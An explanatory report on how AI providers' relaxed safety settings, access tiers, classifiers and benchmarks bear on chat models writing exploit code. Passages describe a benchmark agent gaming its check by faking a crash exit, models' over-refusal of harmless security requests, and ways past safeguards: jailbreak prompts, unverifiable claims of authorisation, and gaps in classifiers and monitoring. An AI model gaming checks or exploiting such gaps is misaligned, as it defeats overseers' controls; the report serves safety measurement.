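# How relaxed safety settings in chat models affect the generation of exploit code

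## What a safety default is and who can change it

Chat models are AI systems that answer requests written in ordinary language, and most of the well-known ones also write computer code. People sometimes ask them for exploit code. An exploit is code, or a specially made input, that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not allow. The companies that make the large chat models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), turn down many requests for exploit code. A safety default is how a model or service treats a risky request when nobody has changed its settings. A relaxation is any change that makes it refuse or block fewer such requests.

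Providers loosen safety defaults for customers they have vetted, developers adjust some settings in the products they build, and anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can alter the model itself. As models become more skilled, it matters more how much exploit code each of these changes adds, how much of it works and who ends up with it. OpenAI first rated one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and develop new exploits for them, even against many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage.

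### Exploits and the people who need them

A vulnerability is the flaw that an exploit uses. One definition from NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in a system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows a vulnerability is real. The security firm VulnCheck places it in the middle of a maturity scale, between "no known public exploit" and a weaponised exploit, and notes that it may fail against most targets. An exploit chain combines two or more vulnerabilities to gain more access than each would give alone. Attacks on web browsers often need a chain because a browser runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, a confined space that an attacker must still escape after taking over the page's process.

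Defenders use all of these. When a security team learns of a new flaw in software it runs, it has to find out whether the flaw is reachable in its own configuration and, after installing the fix, whether the fix worked. The most direct way to check both is to run a proof of concept against a test copy. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives this as a typical defensive task, and adds coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and has to show that it matters. Penetration testers, whom owners hire to break into their systems, need working exploits and sometimes whole chains.

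An attacker can use the same file. TechTarget's *proof of concept (PoC) exploit* describes proofs of concept as harmless in intent but warns that attackers can use one as a blueprint if it is published before a patch exists. A patch doesn't guarantee safety either. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself. It gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation by default while allowing much of the work of finding flaws.

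### One request on its way through the safeguards

OpenAI used the example of a request to write and document a proof of concept for a published flaw in widely used web software. Up to five safeguards may apply before that request produces a working file.

Account and access checks come first, and they are light for ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and warnings or termination for accounts that break the rules, but these reveal little about who the user is. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Customers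 who apply for looser safeguards face stricter checks, and what the provider learns from those checks determines how later safeguards apply to them.

Next, the request is screened by a classifier, a separate AI system that can block traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two stages. In the first, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this second stage on examples of forbidden exchanges, then on variants that imitate likely jailbreaks and on attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these would make large-scale abuse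 possible. Because the probe reads the model's activations, this screening happens while the model is processing the request, not beforehand.

Services handle blocked requests differently. In OpenAI's illustration, a user of default GPT-5.5 sees a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with advice to rephrase or apply for authorised access. On most interfaces, Anthropic passes a flagged Fable 5.1 request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A blocked request can therefore still produce an answer, and refusal counts need to account for this.

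If no classifier intervenes, the model may still decline because of a trained refusal, a behaviour that the provider instils in training and that is stored in the model's parameters. OpenAI also gives an example of this, in which default GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and instead offers a version scanner, detection rules or a write-up without exploit details. The flag and the refusal have much the same effect for the user, who gets no proof of concept either way. However, the provider can switch off a classifier for one customer and keep it on for everyone else, while removing a trained refusal from the parameters requires retraining the model.

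Anthropic's classifiers look for harmful outputs as well as harmful requests. Checking outputs matters most in long coding sessions, where a harmless first request can lead by small steps to an exploit.

In 2025 Anthropic described a monitoring method that summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, so that staff can spot an account whose requests look suspicious only in aggregate. This kind of monitoring will usually miss the first exploit but may prevent later ones. Some monitoring acts sooner. For Astra, OpenAI lists monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, alongside training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably.

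Anthropic calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth". No single safeguard has to be perfect, because if a request gets past one, the next may stop it. When a provider is said to have "removed the safeguards" from a model, it has usually removed one of them and kept the others.

### Who can change what

The provider can change every layer. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with strict safeguards and offers Mythos 5.1, which has identical parameters, to vetted customers with looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November 2026 successors. Mythos still has its trained refusals, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

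In May 2026, OpenAI reduced classifier refusals for approved users of GPT-5.5 and offered a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had trained to be more permissive. Outsiders cannot always tell whether OpenAI has changed the classifiers or the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that a later access tier, Daybreak Blue, supplies GPT-5.6 Sol without its "system-level cyber guardrails". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes the tier as having safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Removing safeguards might well give different test results from tailoring them.

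A developer, meaning a person or company that builds a product on a provider's model, controls less than the provider does. The developer writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and these have some effect on trained refusals. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on many kinds of harmful requests, the model handled them better with the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat website. A product without such instructions would lack that help. A setting can also determine how flagged requests are handled, though neither it nor the system prompt turns a classifier off. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that refusal is one of the options for Fable 5.

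When a provider agrees to loosen a classifier, the customer often has to complete the change. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals, approval alone does not turn on the access for most business products. An administrator must also assign it to specific staff roles or to a specific workspace other than the default one. On individual and small-team plans, the access turns on automatically.

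Users control only the conversation. They can rephrase a request, explain the purpose of the work or say they have permission to test a system. The model cannot verify that permission but may act on the claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A user can therefore make a trained refusal slightly less likely, but only within that chat.

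An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. When someone runs a copy on their own machines, no provider checks their account, runs classifiers on requests or answers, or monitors use afterwards. The only safeguard left is the model's trained refusal, and further training can weaken it, which is how people produce refusal-removed models. The provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own classifiers, and it then acts as the provider for those customers.

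### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rule that Fable 5's classifier uses to decide what to block. The rule sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | What puts a request there | Examples | Default for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Far more useful to attackers than to defenders, openly criminal, or extremely harmful | Ransomware; spyware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
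| High-risk dual use | Dangerous, but part of the daily work of security professionals | Exploit development; penetration testing; escaping from a virtual machine | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
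| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws; debugging; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Exploit development falls under high-risk dual use, meaning that it is useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic says it belongs there because the legitimate case is separated from the harmful one by context, such as who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A hired tester and a thief can send the same sentence, so better classifiers will not fully solve the problem. The missing information has to come from account checks, which is why vetting the customer is the main way to relax the default on exploit code. Anthropic's present scheme has three tiers of access, and exploit development belongs to the middle one, which is open only to organisations. Some acts, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), are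 forbidden in every tier.

The categories are not entirely clear-cut. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that it concedes defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software, because they turn up so often in real attacks. It also counts "high-uplift" vulnerability finding as high-risk, where uplift means what a model adds to what its user could already do with other tools. A flaw falls into this category if other widely available models could not find it. As those models improve, flaws drop out of the category even if Fable has not changed.

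Anthropic has also deliberately relaxed one default. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it applied Fable's cyber classifier to the model but unblocked the search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Fable 5.1 got the same change in September. The default on writing exploits did not change. Anthropic still blocked searching compiled programs, which exist only in machine-readable form, because attackers more often have to work without the source.

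The scheme described above is one company's, and OpenAI set different limits in May 2026. Defenders it had approved could get help with malware analysis and reverse engineering compiled programs, but its safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth and the exploitation of other people's systems.

### The safety margin

Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

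The classifier can be thought of as scoring how dangerous each exchange looks and blocking everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off widens the safety margin but blocks more harmless requests. In an example with invented numbers, 10 of the 10,000 security requests that arrive in a day are harmful. One cut-off catches 8 of the 10 and also blocks 2 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 200. A lower one catches 9 but blocks 6 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 600. The lower cut-off therefore stops one more harmful request and denies an answer to about 400 more legitimate users. That is justified if the ninth request would have done enough damage, which may well be the case for a model that writes exploits better than nearly any human expert.

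Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and said that the false refusals would frustrate users. Fable 5.1 kept a wide margin, although its classifiers block less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. The margin blocks a good deal beyond what Anthropic means to block, so users can't always predict refusals from the published categories. For example, Anthropic's July list counts reverse engineering of malware (taking it apart to see what it does) as benign, yet an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the general models. Narrowing the margin is also a relaxation, and it could in principle let through more defensive work and hardly any more exploit code.

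### Relaxations and jailbreaks

A relaxation changes a model's safeguards, while a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around them without changing them. Both can produce the same code. A relaxation applies to every request of its kind until somebody reverses it, and it requires no skill from the user. A jailbreak works only for some prompts, often takes many attempts, and may stop working once the provider retrains a classifier.

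Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor one gets a request through that lies inside the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful one unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak opens a whole class of harmful requests. (The company has also drafted a severity scale with its industry partners.)

The events of June 2026 show that the grading is open to dispute. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The government imposed its export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic then tested other models and found that every one it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that verdict, but comparison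 with weaker models is the right kind of evidence, because a bypass that yields only what other models provide freely adds little to an attacker's means. The company nevertheless tightened the default for all users by training a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

A relaxation of safety settings is authorised if the provider has granted it, whatever method is used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass its guardrails, by jailbreaking or otherwise, "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and offers adjusted safeguards to those who apply. Unauthorised relaxations also occur on hosted models, for instance when an approved customer passes its looser access on to clients without the separate approval that Anthropic requires. The distinction matters much less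 for models with open weights, because although a licence may allow or forbid changes to the model, no provider vets the person who makes them.

The provider's permission is also separate from the target owner's. Anthropic's policy allows security testing on systems the tester owns or operates, with the owner's consent, or within a bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws). Approval for looser safeguards does not expand the range of permitted testing. A company's in-house attack team that applies for the tier covering exploit development must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A classifier cannot check whether the team has kept that promise when a request for an exploit arrives.

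## How exploit generation and refusal are measured

Relaxing a model's safety settings can make it answer more requests for exploit code without producing more code that works. Researchers therefore measure separately whether the model answers and whether its code works when run. They also measure how often strict default settings refuse legitimate requests.

The completion rate is the share of test requests that a model answers, whether or not the answer works. The refusal rate is the share it declines. The working-exploit rate is the share of attempts whose code succeeds when run against a test target. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines or a classifier blocks.

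In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a 42.4 per cent success rate on ExploitGym, a large set of exploit-writing tasks, with the production safeguards switched off. According to the same announcement, the version released that day declines to write proofs of concept. The 42.4 per cent therefore measures what the model can do, and an ordinary user would have got far less. The announcement also lists a score of 30.4 per cent under the name Claude Fable 5.1, but according to a footnote, that score comes from the less restricted Mythos.

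### Who grades the answers

Partial answers are harder to count than outright refusals. A model may explain a flaw correctly and sketch the attack but leave out the part that makes it work, or it may offer a version scanner instead of the exploit, as default GPT-5.5 did. Such answers count as completions if the grader looks for an explicit "no", but as refusals if the grader looks for working detail. Answers from weaker fallback models further complicate the count.

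Researchers with thousands of answers to grade often use an AI judge, a second model that reads and grades each answer. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) used one to decide whether models had complied with requests for help with cyberattacks. In a related test that asked models to write and run harmful code, the judge only read the code, because running it would have been riskier and more expensive. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious coding requests, notes that CyberSecEval 2 reports no statistic for agreement between graders. Without that statistic, readers can't tell whether a gap of a few percentage points between two models is real or comes from the judge.

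Judging a model's output by reading it is least reliable for the exploit itself. An exploit for a memory flaw depends on where the program keeps its data while it runs, and code with the right structure and convincing comments will fail if one address is wrong. A judge that only reads the code is likely to pass some of these failures. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score exploits from 17 models on eight criteria. Such scores can rank models by the apparent quality of their code, but they don't measure how often the exploits work.

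Grading can also understate how much a model helps an attacker. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sophisticated attacker could turn a partial exploit into a complete one, so an attempt recorded as a failure may still save the attacker work. Some tests account for this by giving partial credit. In one of CyberSecEval 2's memory tests, a model earned 0.5 for overwriting a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) and 1.0 for overwriting it with the desired value. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the attempts fully succeeded and the rest scored zero, or that every attempt earned only partial credit.

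### Tests that run the code

Providers often quote results from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in which success depends on running the code. In each, the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and trying again without human help. Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has fewer tasks but leaves more of the target's defences on. CyberGym (2025) is the oldest and least demanding of the three. Several tasks involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, or the kernel, the core of an operating system.

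| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 41 in V8 | 1,507 in 188 software projects |
| What the agent receives | Source code, the compiled program, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Source code, compiled versions, a short description and the patch | Source code and a description |
| Task | Run code with privileges the agent should not have | Get as far as possible towards running its own code | Reproduce the flaw |
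| What counts as success | The agent submits a secret value, and an AI judge confirms that it used the right flaw | An automatic check at each of 16 steps | The input crashes the old version but not the patched one |

ExploitGym puts a secret value, called a flag, where the agent cannot read it without breaking in. Submitting the flag proves that the agent got in, but not how. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them by some route other than the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues counted only the other 120 as successes, partly because defenders want to know how serious a particular flaw is. The total of 210 is the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can use any flaw that gives access.

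The AI judge has to tell these two kinds of capture apart. Two researchers labelled 58 cases by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, while one built on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both by accepting an exploit for the wrong flaw. In most experiments, both judges graded each capture and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge graded the runs done with Anthropic, which include the highest score.

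The highest ExploitGym score in May 2026 was 157 of 898 tasks, or 17 per cent, by Claude Mythos Preview. The agents had two hours per task, and the targets ran without standard defences such as randomised memory addresses. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of the 157. Scores have since risen considerably. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that score for a model that OpenAI offers only to approved users. Some of the increase may come from looser time limits, since OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with no time limit, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours in a longer trial. The maximum possible score is unknown because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

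Lee and Brumley objected to pass-or-fail scoring and instead divided exploitation into 16 steps, which run from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the target program and controlling part of its memory, to running the attacker's own code. A program checks every step, without an AI judge. It plants fresh random values and requires success in three rounds, so an agent can't pass by copying an address it saw earlier. In early prototypes, an agent could also cheat by making the target program exit as though it had crashed, but the researchers blocked this.

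Scoring by steps shows differences between models that a single pass mark would hide. In the main test, only one of the nine models, Mythos Preview, ran its own code, which it did for 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the other eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control of memory for 16 flaws and Claude Haiku 4.5 for none.

Four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, so the test can no longer measure further progress. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen these older flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the new set. The drop does not show how much of the perfect score came from memorisation, because some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. Test limits also affected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent on the new set under the usual limit of 300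 turns (a turn is one round of thinking and one action), but 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

CyberGym requires only a proof of concept that triggers a crash, which may need much more work to become a usable attack. The best agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in June 2025. A year later, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Among newer benchmarks, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it, and *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) includes the Windows kernel, which ExploitGym leaves out.

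A model's score varies widely across these tests. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym and 13 per cent in the original ExploitGym experiments, and it completed no exploit in ExploitBench's main test. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating scores from such benchmarks as if they shared a common scale, or as estimates of how likely real attacks are.

### False refusals

A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test containing only harmful ones. In April 2024, Bhatt and colleagues at Meta proposed measuring excessive caution with the false refusal rate, the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They put together "borderline" requests, which concern cybersecurity and may look malicious but are harmless, and plotted each model's refusals of these against its refusals of requests for help with attacks.

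Judged on attack requests alone, CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, looked successful because it complied much less often than earlier CodeLlama models and almost as rarely as the best models of the time. But it also falsely refused 70 per cent of the borderline requests, which were harmless, while several other models refused fewer than 15 per cent.

Bhatt and colleagues decided which requests were benign, although they acknowledged that a request for help with scanning a network could be innocent or malicious. Borderline requests are the most likely to be falsely refused, so a false refusal rate of 70 per cent on them does not imply the same rate for ordinary requests. The study also compared open-weight models with closed services such as GPT-4, which may have had extra guardrails. The researchers acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison.

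### From answers to working exploits

To find out how much usable exploit code a relaxation adds, a researcher has to combine two rates:

working exploits per request = completion rate × success rate when the model answers

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers contain a working exploit. If the model completes 1.5 per cent of requests, 0.6 per cent of requests produce a working exploit (0.015 × 0.40 = 0.006). If it completes 95 per cent, 38 per cent of requests do. OpenAI measured these completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the 40 per cent is an assumption.

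Output grows 63-fold in this example only because the success rate stays the same. The rate may well change, since the requests a model answers by default are not a random sample. In another invented case, a model answers 20 of 100 requests by default, mostly simple ones, and 16 of the exploits work. After its safety settings are relaxed, it answers all 100, and 40 work. Completions rise fivefold, but working exploits rise only 2.5-fold. A study that applied the default success rate of 80 per cent to all 100 requests would have predicted 80 working exploits, twice the real number.

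Some benchmark scores reflect both a model's ability and its refusals. ExploitGym counts a refused task as a failure, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons even though OpenAI's filters were off. It solved 54, which is 6.0 per cent of all tasks and 6.3 per cent of those it did not decline. Excluding refused tasks makes little difference here, but it would double the success rate of a model that declined half the tasks.

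### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1.5 per cent, a benchmark that allows a single attempt would report 1.5 per cent, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.985^50) of succeeding at least once.

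Cost is one reason researchers limit attempts. Wang and colleagues ran each ExploitGym task once. They estimated that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, which comes to roughly $31,000 for a full pass. Lee and Brumley made three runs for each flaw and counted every step reached in at least one run. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws, but it typically succeeded in two of the three runs, so a single run would have missed some of them.

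However, a model with a 1.5 per cent chance of answering a request on each try has a 53 per cent chance of answering at least once in 50 tries only if the tries are independent, and they seldom are. A model that fails to exploit a flaw once will probably fail again, and a classifier that has blocked a request will usually block it the next time. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent in four. Four attempts would have solved 96 per cent if they had been independent and the tasks equally hard, but many of the extra attempts went to tasks that were beyond the model. In the extreme case, a model always answers 1.5 per cent of requests and never answers the others, so repeating a refused request 50 times achieves nothing.

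Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and word the next request better. The provider also learns from the failures and may close the account long before the fiftieth try. Measuring the net effect for a given service requires a test with repeated attempts.

### Small samples

Even if a set of tests produces no working exploits, the true success rate may be well above zero. If the true rate is 3 per cent, 100 independent tests will produce no successes about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A researcher who sees no successes in 100 tests can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 3 per cent, 10,000 requests would still yield about 300 working exploits. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a success.

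The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a simulated company network, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that it succeeded in all 12 runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. (The safeguards were off, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear, so the runs measured the model's ability and not its defaults.)

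These limits hold only for requests like those tested. If a classifier blocks 3,000 plainly worded requests, that result doesn't show how much someone with a good jailbreak could obtain.

### Paired comparisons and the choice of requests

Researchers can measure a safeguard most cleanly with a paired comparison, testing the same model with and without it and keeping everything else equal. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the safeguard. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5, which solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's default filters off and none with the filters on and ordinary prompts. The filters stopped 88.2 per cent of attempts before the agent took any action, and in the rest the agent never got beyond exploring the target. The comparison measures only the filters' effect, because the model kept its trained refusals in both conditions. It also does not show how well the filters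 would withstand jailbreaks.

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber isolates the effect of refusal training less well. OpenAI trained the second model both to refuse less and to be better at certain security tasks, so a difference in working exploits could come from either change. The program that runs the agent can also affect results. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts that urged models to continue or to submit their work, the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 gained limited control of memory rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Researchers who change the agent program and the safeguard at the same time can mistake one effect for the other.

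Refusal rates from different studies are even harder to compare, because each study uses its own requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts that OpenAI used in September 2026, so it may have complied with many of the others. In August, the same model had completed only 1.5 per cent of a set of requests for advanced work such as exploit chains. Neither figure is the model's general refusal rate.

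Refusal rates depend on the wording of the prompt and on the agent program, even when the subject is the same. In early tests with simple jailbreak prompts, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused about 40 per cent of exploit requests and GPT-5 more than 82 per cent. After minor changes to the prompts, the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10 per cent, so the gap between old and new models reflects the wording as well as the models. Chen and colleagues caution that these rates do not apply to agents. They cite BountyBench, a benchmark based on rewards for reported flaws, in which OpenAI's coding agent refused 11.2 per cent of the time and the other agents never refused.

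## Providers' reduced-refusal settings and their measured effect

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer vetted customers reduced-refusal access, under which their services refuse fewer security requests. In August 2026 OpenAI published completion rates for a set of advanced security requests at several levels of access. Removing the external screening raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, while a version of the model that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less completed 95.0 per cent of the requests. The comparison provides good evidence about the effect of trained refusals, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the screening classifiers.

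### OpenAI's Daybreak

In May 2026 OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders was called Trusted Access for Cyber. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak, which also covers its security products. It recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or red teaming (attacking an organisation's systems with its consent to find weak points). Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work.

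Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations, although some individuals may have it as an exception, according to OpenAI's help page. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and their planned work, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

What each tier unlocks depends on the model. At the end of November 2026 the arrangement was as follows.

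| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's workspace or organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
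| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

(GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its programming interface in February 2027.)

A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol therefore gets a newer model but loses the looser safeguards. Independent researchers are affected most, because they can't apply for Red and so have no regular route to reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI probably restricts access because these models are more skilled, so loosening their safeguards would expose more capability. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted at the time of Astra's release that OpenAI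 was not making all of its cyber capabilities equally accessible.

Daybreak is off by default even after a company is approved, and the owner of the company's workspace has to enable it for particular users or groups. For programs that call the model directly, an owner enables it project by project. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user must also turn on a switch, and OpenAI warns that requests sent with the switch off will get the standard refusals. Two colleagues at the same approved company can therefore get different answers to the same question, so anyone comparing refusal rates between tiers has to record which setting was on for each request.

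Some safeguards can still block a request under Red. OpenAI's abuse policy also still applies and forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond its scope. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, which make approved accounts harder to take over.

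Customers may use the access only for internal work and may not resell it or build it into products for outsiders. OpenAI serves outsiders through a separate partner programme. Axios reported in August that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others could use the models in security products and client work. This extends the benefits of relaxed settings well beyond the people OpenAI has vetted itself, though what others receive depends on how the partner has built the product.

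### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, ranking and validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
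| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations: testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations that must test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An individual researcher with Defense Access can therefore use one of Anthropic's most capable models with loosened safeguards, while OpenAI's entry tier no longer allows this for its newest models. Anthropic instead restricts the kind of work that researcher can do, and requires Red Team Access for exploit development with any model.

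Anthropic's tier descriptions do not specify which of the two lower tiers covers a proof of concept, a minimal exploit written only to confirm a flaw. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", and often the surest way to validate a vulnerability is to exploit it on a test copy. But exploit development falls under Red Team Access, so a defender may have to try writing a proof of concept to find out whether Defense Access allows it.

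Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team applicants must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices, controls on outbound network traffic and phishing-resistant login. A testing firm also needs independent evidence of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A small firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, has public information about its services and can show a recent client reference or redacted report.

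Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Even an organisation that runs a power grid must show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

These checks supply some of the context that a classifier lacks, but mostly about the organisation. They can establish that a testing firm is real and has done honest work, but not that the system named in a particular request belongs to the firm's client.

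Every tier prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious intent. The programme loosens only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, not those for other fields such as biology. Most customers must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. In effect, Anthropic screens individual requests less strictly but checks accounts and monitors later activity more closely.

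As with Daybreak, an administrator usually has to turn on the access, except on Individual and Team plans. On Team plans, the access applies to every user. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the user limit for one of the two upper tiers loses the access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest example of how Anthropic relaxes safeguards, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version that made the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. The October tiers later opened the newer Mythos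 models to many more customers.

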